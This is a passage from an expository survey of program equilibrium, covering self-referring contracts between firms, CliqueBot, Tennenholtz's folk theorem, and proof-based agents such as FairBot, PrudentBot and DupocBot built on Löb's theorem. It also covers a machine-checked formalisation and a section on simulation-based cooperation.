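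A self-referring definition replaces the endless sentence with a short one. A reciprocal law exempts residents of any state that has a reciprocal law, and taxes everyone else. This definition is circular in the same way as that of a constrained maximiser, which didn't settle who counted as one. But a law is a text, so "reciprocal" can mean "worded exactly like this one". A tax official can then compare the two laws word for word, without first working out whom either exempts.

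Peters and Szentes start with a general language and prove that players can write the contracts they need in it. It would be easier to add the word "reciprocal" to the list of permitted contracts and declare what it does, but they object that this comes close to assuming the result. It would also require new words for every new situation, such as one in which the first state grants a full exemption and the second only a partial one.

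### Two firms and one customer

Szentes (2015), in *Contractible Contracts in Common Agency Problems*, works through a case with two firms that sell similar goods to one customer. The customer is equally likely to be type A or type B, and only the customer knows which. The table shows how much each type would pay for each good.

| | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm 1's good** | 9 | 8.5 |
| **Firm 2's good** | 8.5 | 9 |

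The customer wants only one of the goods. Production costs nothing, and prices are whole numbers from 0 to 10.

If the firms simply set prices, competition keeps prices at 2 or below. When both charge 3, each sells half the time and earns 1.5 on average, but either could cut its price to 2, sell every time and earn 2. When both charge 2, each earns 1 on average, and cutting its price to 1 would earn it no more. Their joint profit is therefore at most 2. If they colluded, they could both charge 9 and make 9 together.

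In Szentes's model, each firm publishes a contract that sets its price based on the other firm's contract and a message from the customer.

| | Firm 1's price | Firm 2's price |
|---|---|---|
| **Other contract is the expected one, message is "A"** | 9 | 10 |
| **Other contract is the expected one, message is anything else** | 10 | 9 if the message is "B", otherwise 10 |
| **Other contract is different** | 0 | 0 |

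A type A customer who tells the truth can buy from Firm 1 for 9, which is what the good is worth to them. Lying doesn't help, because no message brings either price below 9. The same is true of type B and Firm 2. Each firm makes a sale half the time, so it earns 4.5 on average.

If Firm 2 submits any other contract, Firm 1's price falls to 0. Even a type B customer would pay only 0.5 more for Firm 2's good than for Firm 1's, so Firm 2 can't sell at a price of 1 or more, and it earns nothing. The same applies to Firm 1, so neither firm gains by changing its contract.

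### Naming a contract without containing it

The firms can't write these contracts by quoting each other's in full. Firm 1's contract would have to include all of Firm 2's, which would have to include all of Firm 1's, so each would have to be longer than the other.

Szentes solves this with Gödel coding, a method from mathematical logic that gives every possible text its own whole number, from which anyone can recover the text. One contract can then refer to another by number. But if Firm 1 writes the number of Firm 2's contract into its own contract, the number of Firm 1's contract changes. Firm 2 then has to update its contract, which changes that contract's number too. Peters and Szentes point out that there is generally no contract that contains its own number.

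The way out is to use the numbers of blank forms. Each firm first drafts a form with two blanks, *x* and *y*.

- **Form 1:** Decode *y* and write the numbers *x* and *y* in the blanks of the resulting text. If the other firm's contract is identical to the result, charge 9 if the message is "A" and 10 if it isn't. Otherwise, charge 0.
- **Form 2:** Decode *x* and write the numbers *x* and *y* in the blanks of the resulting text. If the other firm's contract is identical to the result, charge 9 if the message is "B" and 10 if it isn't. Otherwise, charge 0.

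Each form is a text, so it has a code number even before it becomes a contract. Suppose Form 1 is number 17 and Form 2 is number 42, although real code numbers would be enormous. Each firm turns its own form into a contract by writing 17 for *x* and 42 for *y*.

To apply Firm 1's contract, a judge decodes 42, finds Form 2, and fills in its blanks with 17 and 42. The result is Firm 2's contract, word for word. To apply Firm 2's contract, the judge decodes 17 and rebuilds Firm 1's contract in the same way. Neither contract contains the other. The numbers never need updating, because filling in a copy of a form doesn't change the number of the blank original. The judge doesn't need to know Gödel coding beforehand, because the contract can include an explanation of it.

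Programmers use the same trick to write a quine, a program that prints its own text. Here is an English version:

> Write the following, then write it again in quotation marks: "Write the following, then write it again in quotation marks:"

Anyone who follows this instruction ends up with the same line. The words in quotation marks are like a blank form, and the words before them are the directions for filling it in.

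When both players have the same role, as in the prisoner's dilemma, a single form with one blank is enough. Its instructions are to decode *x*, write *x* in the blank of the resulting text, and cooperate only if the other player's contract is identical to the result. Once a player fills in the blank with the form's own number, the form becomes a contract to cooperate only with exact copies of itself.

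### Programs that read each other

Writers on computability had already found a program that does this. Preston McAfee described one in a 1984 technical report, and J. V. Howard (not the Nigel Howard of the metagames) proposed the same idea in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (1988). According to Nakayama's *Mutual Cooperation and Unilateral Altruism in a One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma*, Howard called his program a self-recognition player and wrote it in both English and a programming language. Ariel Rubinstein discussed games between such machines in a 1998 book on bounded rationality.

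Tennenholtz (2004) introduced the term "program equilibrium" in *Program Equilibrium*. He traced the idea to John von Neumann's 1945 report on the design of an early computer. Von Neumann explained that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read.

In a program game, each player submits a program instead of choosing an action. Each program can read the others and then outputs an action or a set of probabilities for choosing one. The players receive the payoffs of the original game. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of the program game.

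Tennenholtz's example is two programmers who each decide whether to open their disk space to public use. This is another prisoner's dilemma, with opening the space as cooperation. Each can submit this program, which later writers call CliqueBot:

> If the other program is identical to this one, cooperate. Otherwise, defect.

Two CliqueBots cooperate and get 3 each. If one player submits anything else, the texts no longer match and the other player's CliqueBot defects. The player who switched then gets 1 by defecting or 0 by cooperating. Both are less than 3, so two CliqueBots are in equilibrium.

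CliqueBot avoids the regress because it only compares texts and doesn't predict what the other program will do. Tennenholtz's programming language has no loops, so every program eventually stops. The language also lets a program refer to its own text directly, so the programmer doesn't have to write a quine. The players still have to trust that the programs they read are the ones that will run.

As with the divorce lawyers, mutual defection is still an equilibrium. Nakayama gives an evolutionary reason to expect cooperation anyway. In a population of defectors, a few self-recognition players get 1 against the defectors, as everyone else does, but 3 against each other, so they spread. A defector who enters a population of self-recognition players gets 1, while they get 3 with each other.

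### What programs can achieve

Tennenholtz extended the idea to any number of players and any game with finitely many actions. All the players submit the same program, which contains each player's part in an agreed plan and a set of punishments that would hold each player to the minimax payoff. Each copy compares the other players' programs with its own text, one by one. If it finds one that differs, it carries out its part in punishing that player. Otherwise it carries out its part in the plan.

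A player who submits a different program therefore gets at most the minimax payoff, and has no reason to deviate if the plan gives them at least that much. Tennenholtz's folk theorem states that the payoffs available in program equilibrium are exactly those that are feasible and give every player at least the minimax payoff.

"Feasible" has a narrower meaning here than in the folk theorem for commitment devices, because Tennenholtz's programs can randomise only independently of each other. In fight-or-relinquish, for example, commitment devices can give each player an average of 5, but these programs can give each player only 3⅛.

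The limit comes from his model and doesn't apply to all programs. *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time* (Fortnow 2009) allows programs of any kind and reduces the payoffs the longer the programs run. Its folk theorem does include payoffs from correlated play.

### Why a deviator can't get less than the minimax payoff

Szentes notes that Tennenholtz proved only half of his theorem. The proof shows that programs can support all these payoffs, but not that they can't support lower ones. The other half is easy to prove for two players who can randomise, because either can submit a program that plays a safe strategy and secures the minimax payoff.

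The answer is less obvious if the players can't randomise. Suppose Holmes and Moriarty must each write a contract that picks a definite station. Moriarty could get 100 by going wherever Holmes goes, so his minimax payoff is now 100. If Holmes could see Moriarty's choice before making his own, he could hold Moriarty to 0. A contract that responds to Moriarty's contract might seem to give Holmes this advantage.

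Peters and Szentes prove that it doesn't. Holmes's contract has to specify a definite station in response to any contract that Moriarty might write. Moriarty can therefore write a contract that computes which station Holmes's contract specifies in response to that same text, and sends Moriarty there to catch him. Gödel coding makes the self-reference possible. The same diagonal argument showed earlier that Moriarty can't have a program that beats every opponent, but here it works in his favour.

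No contract in the language can send Holmes wherever Moriarty's contract doesn't send Moriarty for every contract Moriarty might write, because it would give no consistent answer to the one Moriarty has just written. Holmes can also use the same trick to escape any particular contract of Moriarty's. The chase therefore has no equilibrium in contracts without randomising, just as it had none in definite choices of station.

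The argument works for other games too. Suppose that for every response by the other player's contract, there was some action the deviator could never combine with it. The deviator could then write a contract that finds the response to its own text and takes the action ruled out for that response. This is a contradiction, so there must be at least one response that the deviator can combine with any action. By choosing the best reply to that response, the deviator gets at least the minimax payoff.

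A contract needs only one punishment for each player, however that player deviates, because tailoring the punishment to what the deviator wrote can't lower their payoff any further.

### When players know different things

The published version of *Definable and Contractible Contracts* (Peters and Szentes, 2012) compares the outcomes that contracts can support with those a central mechanism designer could support by collecting information from the players and coordinating their actions. Contracts can support any outcome that gives every player at least the minimax payoff, provided the players have no private information. When they do, contracts generally support fewer outcomes than a designer could.

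Because contracts are public, they can reveal a firm's costs. Suppose a firm would offer one contract if its costs were low and another if they were high. Its competitors can honour an agreement that depends on those costs by listing both contracts as acceptable and responding differently to each. But a competitor who wants to break the agreement can also infer the firm's costs from its contract and set its own price accordingly. The firm may therefore prefer to offer the same contract in both cases, but then the agreement can't depend on its costs.

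A designer can keep players' reports confidential, but Szentes describes the contracts as equivalent to a scheme in which everyone announces their information publicly and anyone who stays out can make their own commitments depend on the announcements. A contract can also limit a player to certain actions without picking one. Players may want this because it lets them use private information without revealing it beforehand.

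*Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) studies programs for cases where players can't cooperate without knowing each other's private information. In its model, players can disclose information that others can verify, and can make the disclosure conditional.

### Small differences in wording

CliqueBot defects against any program that isn't an exact copy, even if the only difference is an extra space. If one programmer writes "otherwise, defect" and the other writes "else, defect", both programs defect and each player gets 1. The programmers had the same goal and the same idea, but they needed to agree on the exact text beforehand. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, call Tennenholtz's equilibria "very brittle" and study programs that run their opponents instead of comparing texts.

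A program would do better to cooperate with every program that behaves the same way it does, but Rice's theorem, a result in computability theory, implies that no program can always tell whether two programs behave identically.

Peters and Szentes suggested in 2009 that their contracts could avoid this problem by responding to what another contract does, however it is worded. No contract can do this in every case. One that always recognised equivalent contracts could also be used to separate the true statements of arithmetic from the false ones, which the logician Alfred Tarski proved no formula of arithmetic can do.

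Nakayama offers a partial solution by grouping programs into families that share a common ancestor. A family might contain all the programs made by adding certain redundant instructions to an original. A program can check whether another belongs to its family, so a "kin-recognition player" can cooperate with its whole family and defect against everyone else. Unlike CliqueBot, it can cooperate with programs whose text differs from its own, but members of different families still defect against each other.

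Under this solution, every such family has a program outside it that behaves exactly like its members. Otherwise, checking for family membership would be a test for identical behaviour, which Rice's theorem rules out. The outsider cooperates with every member of the family, as they do with each other. But they don't recognise it as a member, so they defect against it, and it gets 0 while they get 5. It also defects against its own copy. Nakayama calls this program altruistic and shows that it would die out in an evolving population.

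### Who pays for the cooperation

The two firms' contracts raise their joint profit from at most 2 to 9, and the whole gain comes from the customer. Under competition, the customer would pay at most 2 for a good worth 9 and gain at least 7, but under the contracts the customer pays 9 and gains nothing. Competition authorities would call this cooperation between the firms collusion.

The folk theorems guarantee the minimax payoff only to those who write the contracts, so the customer is not protected. The customer can send messages and refuse to buy, but can't threaten to punish the firms. Szentes proves that if there is no private information, the outcomes that contracts can support don't depend on the customers' preferences.

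Some evidence of this harm comes from real markets. Szentes cites James Hess and Eitan Gerstner's 1991 study of two supermarket chains in North Carolina, Winn-Dixie and Food Lion. They found that when Winn-Dixie promised to match its competitors' prices, prices became coordinated and shoppers were worse off. Maria Arbatskaya and colleagues found in 2004 that price-matching promises typically weaken competition in a range of industries. Most studies find no such effect for promises to beat a competitor's price. These policies depend on posted prices, not whole contracts, so they test Szentes's model only indirectly.

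Some economists consider the evidence too mixed to justify a ban on such promises. Szentes argues that the law should prohibit contracts that depend on other contracts, at least in markets where each customer buys from only one seller. In his model, competition between sellers of identical goods would otherwise be efficient, but such contracts let them act as a monopoly. Competitive prices remain an equilibrium, so the model doesn't predict that firms will always collude.

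## Cooperation by proof

CliqueBot can cooperate only with exact copies of itself. A more flexible program could try to prove what the other will do. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, studied a program of this kind called FairBot:

> Search for a proof that the other program cooperates with this one. If there is one, cooperate. Otherwise, defect.

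FairBot looks for proofs in Peano Arithmetic, the standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. Gödel coding lets these proofs refer to programs, including FairBot itself. We first assume FairBot can search all proofs, however long, which no real computer could do.

FairBot's move is easy to work out against some opponents. CooperateBot always cooperates, and this has a short proof, so FairBot cooperates too. DefectBot always defects. If the axioms are sound, meaning they prove only true statements, they cannot prove that DefectBot cooperates, so FairBot defects.

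Two FairBots cooperate with each other if their proof searches are long enough, but it is harder to see why. Each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, so a proof would apparently have to show that the first proves that the second proves that the first proves, and so on without end. No proof is infinitely long, so both searches seem bound to fail, leaving both programs to defect. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, reports asking dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what happens in a version of this case. All of them gave either the wrong answer or an invalid argument for the right one.

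In fact, the two FairBots cooperate. According to Barasz and colleagues, Vladimir Slepnev was the first to prove it, in an unpublished draft.

### Löb's theorem

Slepnev's proof uses a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Let □*p* stand for the statement that *p* has a proof, and let ⊢ mean "Peano Arithmetic proves". The theorem states:

> If ⊢ □*p* → *p*, then ⊢ *p*.

In words, if the axioms prove that *p* is true provided it has a proof, then they prove *p* itself. This is surprising because the assumption looks weak. Critch gives the example of the Riemann hypothesis, an unproved conjecture in number theory. A mathematician might readily grant that the hypothesis is true if the axioms prove it, but the axioms can prove this conditional only if they also prove the hypothesis.

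Löb's theorem makes more sense for statements that come true because someone establishes them. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) describes a story by the logician Raymond Smullyan about a cure that works only if the patient believes in it. Smullyan used the theorem to argue that the cure is bound to work.

FairBot's cooperation is self-fulfilling in the same way. Let *p* be the statement that FairBot cooperates with FairBot. If *p* has a proof, FairBot finds it and cooperates, which makes *p* true. Peano Arithmetic can prove this implication from FairBot's definition, so by Löb's theorem it also proves *p*.

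That argument treats the two programs as one. Barasz and colleagues give a longer version that works for two FairBots with different texts. Let *A* be the statement that the first cooperates with the second, and *B* the statement that the second cooperates with the first. Peano Arithmetic proves each of these lines:

1. □*B* → *A* and □*A* → *B*, because each program cooperates if it finds a proof that the other does.
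2. (□*A* and □*B*) → (*A* and *B*), which combines the two parts of line 1.
3. □(*A* and *B*) → (□*A* and □*B*), because anyone who can prove both statements together can prove each separately.
4. □(*A* and *B*) → (*A* and *B*), from lines 3 and 2.
5. *A* and *B*, from line 4 by Löb's theorem.

Both searches therefore succeed, and both programs cooperate. This conclusion doesn't require the proof system to be sound, because each program cooperates as soon as it finds the proof. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) nevertheless assumes soundness to get from the proof to the programs' actual behaviour.

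To see how this avoids the regress, we need the proof of Löb's theorem itself. It uses Gödel coding to construct a sentence Ψ that refers to itself. Ψ is equivalent to "if Ψ has a proof, then *p*". The argument then runs as follows:

1. Suppose Ψ has a proof. Then there is also a proof that Ψ has one, because checking a proof is a mechanical task that arithmetic can describe.
2. Ψ states that if it has a proof, then *p*. Putting this together with step 1 gives a proof of *p*. So □Ψ → □*p*.
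3. By assumption, □*p* → *p*. So □Ψ → *p*.
4. Step 3 is exactly what Ψ states, so we have proved Ψ.
5. Since Ψ has a proof, step 3 gives us *p*.

The argument takes only five steps. The self-reference in Ψ replaces the seemingly long chain of mutual predictions, much as the definition of a reciprocal law replaced an endless sentence.

Two programs that copy each other could both cooperate or both defect. FairBot's rule determines which, because it acts on proofs of cooperation. Mutual defection isn't self-fulfilling in the same way, since the programs would defect only if there were no proof of cooperation, and Peano Arithmetic, if it is consistent, can't prove that any statement lacks a proof. This follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. An inconsistent system proves everything, so if Peano Arithmetic proved that some statement had no proof, it would also prove its own consistency,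 which the theorem rules out.

### Cooperating without being too generous

No opponent can exploit FairBot if the axioms are sound, because FairBot cooperates only when it has proved that the other program does. Two FairBots are therefore in program equilibrium. A player who switches to another program gets at most 3 if the new program cooperates and 1 if it defects.

FairBot is also much less sensitive than CliqueBot to how its opponent is written. Two FairBots cooperate even if they are written in different programming languages. They can also use different proof systems, provided that both systems can prove everything that some suitable weaker system can.

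But FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, and gets 3 when it could safely have had 5 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues consider this a flaw. They imagine someone with a cold deciding whether to go out and infect their friends. The virus could defect by mutating and putting the person in hospital, where it might start a larger outbreak, but this is very unlikely. This could formally be a prisoner's dilemma in which the virus always cooperates, yet few people would feel obliged to spread it in return. Anyone who cared about the virus's welfare as much as their friends' would have different payoffs, and the game would no longer be a prisoner's dilemma.

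Their alternative, PrudentBot, adds a second test:

> Cooperate if Peano Arithmetic proves that the other program cooperates with this one, and a slightly stronger system proves that the other program defects against DefectBot. Otherwise, defect.

CooperateBot fails the second test because it cooperates with everyone. With the usual payoffs, the four programs get the following results against each other.

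| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | FairBot | PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CooperateBot** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **DefectBot** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| **FairBot** | 3, 3 | 1, 1 | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| **PrudentBot** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |

Against these opponents, PrudentBot never does worse than FairBot, and it does better against CooperateBot.

The second test needs a stronger system, PA+1, because of Gödel's theorem. FairBot defects against DefectBot only because there is no proof that DefectBot cooperates, and Peano Arithmetic can't prove that a statement has no proof in Peano Arithmetic. PA+1 adds the axiom that Peano Arithmetic is consistent. Since Peano Arithmetic proves that DefectBot defects, PA+1 can prove that Peano Arithmetic doesn't also prove that it cooperates. If PrudentBot used Peano Arithmetic for both tests, it would defect against its own copy.

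### Modal agents

FairBot and PrudentBot belong to a class that Barasz and colleagues call modal agents, after modal logic, the logic of notions such as provability. A modal agent's action depends only on which statements about its opponent's actions have proofs. These statements can be about how the opponent acts toward the agent itself or toward simpler modal agents. CliqueBot isn't a modal agent, because it can respond differently to two programs that provably behave the same way.

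A computer can work out what two modal agents do by evaluating their rules level by level, without searching for proofs. At level 0, every statement counts as proved. At each later level, a statement counts as proved if it was true at all the earlier levels. The actions eventually stop changing, and these final actions are the ones the agents take.

| Level | FairBot against FairBot | FairBot against DefectBot |
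|---|---|---|
| **0** | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| **1** | Cooperates | Defects |
| **2 and above** | Cooperates | Defects |

At level 0, even the claim that DefectBot cooperates counts as proved, so FairBot cooperates. DefectBot defects at level 0, so the claim no longer counts as proved at level 1, and FairBot defects from that level on. In effect, PrudentBot's stronger system excludes level 0, which is the only level where FairBot cooperates with DefectBot.

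PrudentBot has to check how its opponent acts toward a third program. Barasz and colleagues proved that a modal agent that checks only how its opponent acts toward the agent itself can't both cooperate with FairBot and defect against CooperateBot. If the agent provably cooperates with FairBot, then FairBot and CooperateBot both provably cooperate with the agent, so it can't distinguish them.

They also looked for a best modal agent and found several obstacles. If two modal agents ever act differently, there is a third that cooperates with one and defects against the other, so an agent that does well against most opponents can still meet one that punishes it. There are also slow versions of FairBot, which defect at all the early levels, and any modal agent that defects against DefectBot will fail to reach mutual cooperation with a sufficiently slow one.

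### Proofs of limited length

Real programs have to stop searching for a proof at some point. Critch studied a version of FairBot that considers only proofs of up to *k* characters. It is now usually called DupocBot, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation".

If *k* is too small, the program misses even simple proofs. Critch and colleagues point out that it takes more than 10 characters to prove that DefectBot defects, though a billion would be plenty.

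Two DupocBots cooperate if *k* is large enough, even though the limit seems to make the regress worse, since an endless chain of proofs about proofs won't fit into *k* characters. When Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what the two bots would do, about 95% expected them to defect.

Critch proved this with a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. Let *p*(*k*) be a statement about the number *k*, such as "two DupocBots with limit *k* cooperate". Suppose the proof system proves that, for every *k*, *p*(*k*) is true if it has a proof of at most *f*(*k*) characters. If *f* grows fast enough, the system also proves *p*(*k*) for every *k* above some threshold.

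How fast *f* must grow depends on how much each step of Löb's argument adds to the length of the proof. The system must be able to write *k* in about log *k* symbols, as binary notation does. Critch also lets it abbreviate long, recurring expressions. Most importantly, the system must be able to verify its own proofs without using too much space. If verifying a proof of *n* characters takes another proof at most a fixed multiple of *n* in length, then *f*(*k*) only has to grow faster than log *k*. For DupocBot, *f*(*k*) is *k* itself, which grows much faster.

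The proof fits within the length limit because one general argument covers every *k* above the threshold. To apply it to a particular *k*, the program only needs to write out that number and add a few symbols. If the limit *k* is a trillion characters, writing the number takes 40 binary digits.

The theorem doesn't give the size of the threshold, and finding the proof could take far too long. A program that tries every string in alphabetical order needs time that grows exponentially with the length of the proof. Critch and colleagues reply that the theorem holds for any search order. If both programs tried the right proof first, they would finish in a fraction of a second, but their programmers would need to know which proof to put first, and that depends on how the other program works. Critch and colleagues conjecture that an ordinary computer could run two DupocBots with a smarter search,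 but leave this as an open problem.

Critch's result also covers programs that differ in more than wording. He calls a program fair if it cooperates whenever it finds a proof that its opponent cooperates. The program must also consider longer proofs when its opponent's text is longer. Any two fair programs cooperate if their limits on proof length are large enough, even if the limits differ.

He also uses these programs to question causal decision theory. Two of them run on computers in separate rooms and print their answers at the same time. Neither printout affects the other, but the answers are logically connected. No program can get 5 by printing D while a FairBot prints C, because the FairBot would have had to prove the false statement that its opponent prints C.

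### Payor's lemma

A result known as Payor's lemma, after James Payor, gives a shorter route to cooperation that doesn't need the self-referring sentence Ψ:

> If ⊢ □(□*p* → *p*) → *p*, then ⊢ *p*.

The assumption is that *p* is true if there is a proof that *p* is self-fulfilling. The lemma takes only five steps:

1. *p* → (□*p* → *p*), because if *p* is true, it is true whether or not it has a proof.
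2. □*p* → □(□*p* → *p*), because step 1 turns any proof of *p* into a proof of □*p* → *p*.
3. □*p* → *p*, from step 2 and the assumption.
4. □(□*p* → *p*), because we have just proved step 3.
5. *p*, from step 4 and the assumption.

This uses only two facts about proofs. If we have proved a statement, the system can prove that the statement has a proof, and proofs of "if A, then B" and of A can be combined into a proof of B. Löb's theorem also needs the system to prove, for any statement, that if the statement has a proof, then there is a proof that it has one.

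However, the lemma requires a program that looks for a proof that mutual cooperation is self-fulfilling, rather than a proof that its opponent cooperates, as FairBot does. The program cooperates if it finds such a proof. If every player submits a program of this kind, the lemma applies with *p* as the statement that all of them cooperate, regardless of the number of players.

It doesn't give a shorter proof that two FairBots cooperate. FairBot's definition only gives us □*p* → *p*, and we would need Löb's theorem to get from there to the lemma's assumption.

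If proofs can be any length, Löb's theorem implies that the new program cooperates exactly when mutual cooperation has a proof, so no opponent can exploit it. Its safety is less certain when proof length is limited. Against a defector, the program might find a short proof that mutual cooperation has no short proof. The statement "if mutual cooperation has a short proof, it happens" would then be trivially true, so the program would cooperate and get 0.

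In 2022, Critch and colleagues asked whether anyone could prove Löb's theorem without a sentence like Ψ. Payor's lemma avoids Ψ but isn't a proof of Löb's theorem, because it starts from a stronger assumption. Critch and colleagues hoped that a more intuitive proof would make the idea easier to apply to human institutions. For example, two companies could inspect each other's policies and then sign a statement predicting that they will cooperate. If each has a policy of cooperating once it knows the other will, the statement is self-fulfilling and, unlike a contract, doesn't need anyone to enforce it.

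### When giving the benefit of the doubt backfires

Critch and colleagues also studied DupocBot's mirror image, CupodBot, which cooperates unless it finds a proof of at most *k* characters that its opponent defects. It never exploits anyone, because it defects only after proving that its opponent will defect. It seems friendlier than DupocBot, so we might expect it to cooperate more easily.

Two CupodBots both defect if *k* is large enough. If there is a short proof that they defect, each finds it and defects, so the bounded version of Löb's theorem implies that they do defect. If *k* is too small for them to prove anything, they both cooperate. A longer search therefore prevents cooperation between two CupodBots, although it makes cooperation possible between two DupocBots.

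Critch and colleagues apply this to institutions that cooperate only because they don't understand each other well enough to predict a betrayal. They argue that, before opening itself to inspection, each institution should adopt a policy of cooperating when it can confirm that the other will.

Another of their programs, CIMCIC, cooperates if it proves that its own cooperation implies the other program's. If *k* is large enough, CIMCIC cooperates with DupocBot and with a copy of itself, even though two copies might seem stuck because each is prepared to cooperate only if the other does.

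The programs can also randomise. Suppose each program looks for a proof that the other cooperates with probability at least *q*. If it finds one, it cooperates with probability *q*. If *q* is at least one half and *k* is large enough, both cooperate with probability at least 2*q* − 1. When *q* is 0.9, both cooperate at least 80% of the time, or 81% if their random choices are independent.

### Swapping C and D

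Critch and colleagues couldn't determine what happens when DupocBot meets CupodBot, but the answer is easy if their proof searches are unlimited. CupodBot cooperates only if its search fails, and Peano Arithmetic can't prove that an unlimited search fails. DupocBot therefore finds no proof of cooperation and defects. CupodBot can't prove that DupocBot's search fails either, so it cooperates. This argument doesn't work for limited searches, because there might be a short proof that a limited search fails.

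They conjectured that the outcome was the same, but Critch and colleagues noticed a gap in the symmetry argument for this. The argument is that each program is the other with C and D swapped, so they should take opposite actions, and DupocBot must be the one that defects because it never cooperates with a defector. But both programs use the same proof checker, in which C and D are not swapped. If it represents cooperation as 0 and defection as 1, for instance, a proof about one action might be slightly longer than the matching proof about the other, so only one of them might fit within the limit.

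Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, closed the gap by building a proof system that treats the two actions alike. They added two symbols to Peano Arithmetic, one for each action, and an axiom stating that one symbol is 0 and the other is 1, without specifying which is which. The axiom appears in both possible orders, and every symbol adds the same amount to a proof's length. They also chose names for the programs so that swapping the two symbols in DupocBot's name gives CupodBot's name. The argument then works:

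1. If we swap the two symbols throughout a valid proof, we get a valid proof of the swapped statement, with the same length.
2. A program's search therefore succeeds exactly when the swapped program's search for the swapped statement does.
3. So if we swap C and D in both programs, both of their actions are swapped too.
4. Doing this to DupocBot and CupodBot gives the same two programs in the opposite roles, so they must take opposite actions.
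5. DupocBot never cooperates with a defector, so DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates.

For proof systems with this symmetry, DupocBot gets 5 and CupodBot gets 0 for every value of *k*. The outcome might well be the same in other proof systems, but this argument doesn't prove it.

Duclaux and colleagues also found a mistake in the 2022 paper about DIMCID, a program that defects if it proves that its own cooperation would imply the other's defection. If *k* is large enough, DIMCID defects against every program, including CooperateBot, which never defects. The 2022 paper says, as an easy example, that DIMCID cooperates with CooperateBot.

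This happens because logic counts "if I cooperate, you defect" as true whenever I don't cooperate, whatever you do. A proof that DIMCID defects therefore leads directly to a proof of the statement it tries to prove, and finding that proof makes it defect. This makes its defection self-fulfilling, so by Löb's theorem it defects. The refutation doesn't use the symmetry between C and D, so it should hold in any system where the bounded version of Löb's theorem does, though perhaps with a different threshold.

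### Proofs checked by machine

Mistakes like this are easy to make, so Duclaux and colleagues wrote their proofs in Lean 4, a language that lets a computer check every step. The code has about 159,000 lines, most of them written by language models over two months. A small program called the kernel checks each proof, so it doesn't matter who or what wrote it. Readers still have to trust the kernel, a library of mathematical logic, and ten definitions that describe the programs and the proof system. The check shows that the results follow from those definitions, but not that the definitions fit any program people use.

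About 96,000 of the lines prove that the system can verify its own proofs without using too much space. Critch and colleagues had assumed that the space needed grows in proportion to the length of the proof. Duclaux and colleagues proved only that it grows no faster than a polynomial of degree 16. This weaker result is enough because the argument only requires verifying proofs that are very short compared with *k*.

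They determined the outcome of 69 of the 78 possible pairings of twelve programs, including each program with its own copy. The other nine depend on how long a proof that a search fails has to be. Such a proof could have to be longer than any the search covers. For example, suppose a program searches for a proof of at most *k* characters that it defects against its own copy, cooperates if it finds one, and defects otherwise. If the search succeeded, the program would cooperate and the proof would be wrong. So the search fails and the program defects, but no proof of at most *k* characters can show this. Nobody knows in general how much longer such proofs have to be.

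PrudentBot has the same problem. Its second test requires a proof that the opponent defects against DefectBot, and DupocBot does so only because its proof search fails. If both of PrudentBot's searches have the same limit as DupocBot's, it is not known whether PrudentBot cooperates with DupocBot, or even with its own copy. It defects against both if there is no short enough proof that their searches fail when they face DefectBot. A much higher limit for the second search might solve this, because a long proof could check all the short ones and show that none works. Barasz and colleagues said that their results would carry over to limited proofs only "with the right parameters".

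### Programs that are too opaque

These results concern programs of a few lines, and real programs are much harder to analyse. A neural network's behaviour depends on a huge number of parameters, and there may be no short proof of what it will do. DupocBot defects against any program it can't analyse, even one that would have cooperated.

Critch and colleagues see it as an advantage that DupocBot rewards programs that are easy to understand but not tangled ones. This gives programmers a reason to write clearly if they have the choice, but it doesn't help those whose most capable programs are opaque.

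However, the proof only needs to cover the part of the program that chooses the action. A company could let a short DupocBot decide whether to cooperate, and use a neural network for everything else. The other side could then ignore the network if it could prove that the network can't override the decision. The proof is much harder if cooperating means behaving well over a long period, because the network would then be making the choices that determine whether the company cooperates.

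Another response is that programs might not need strict proofs. Critch and colleagues argue that the results depend on a few general abilities: representing numbers and computations, deriving beliefs from other beliefs, and reasoning about how one derives beliefs and the resources this takes. They expect very general reasoners to have these abilities, but don't prove a version of the theorem for systems that learn from data. Their randomising programs don't fill this gap, because they still rely on strict proofs about each other's probabilities.

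Barasz and colleagues described the reliable exchange of source code as artificial and warned that the computations might be intractably long. They wrote that their theorems show this kind of cooperation is possible, but not that it is practical. Duclaux and colleagues also acknowledged a gap between their toy programs and large neural networks, and suggested that research into how networks work internally could help to close it.

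The objection is right in practice for today's neural networks, although it doesn't affect the theorems. But an opponent can still run a program that nobody can analyse, and see what it does without understanding why.

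## Cooperation by simulation that is sure to stop

The obvious way to use simulation is to run the other player's program and copy what it does. In *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (Filan, 2026), Oesterheld, a computer scientist who studies program games, says this would work if the players chose in turn. Suppose Ann submits the copying program and Bob sees it before he picks his own. Bob gets 3 if his program cooperates and 1 if it defects, so he picks one that cooperates.

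If both players submit the copying program, each run waits for the next one to finish, so neither program ever outputs a move, as with Binmore's machines. A fixed limit on the number of levels would end the chain, but each program would have to pass the count on to the next, and only the real programs would start with the full count. Bob could then submit a program that defects when it receives the full count and cooperates otherwise. Bob's program would cooperate in Ann's simulation, so Ann's real program would cooperate, while Bob's real program would defect and Bob would get 5.

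### Stopping at random

Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, proposed a program that stops at random instead of counting. It is now usually called the ε-grounded FairBot:

> With probability ε, cooperate. Otherwise, run the other program against this one and do what it does.

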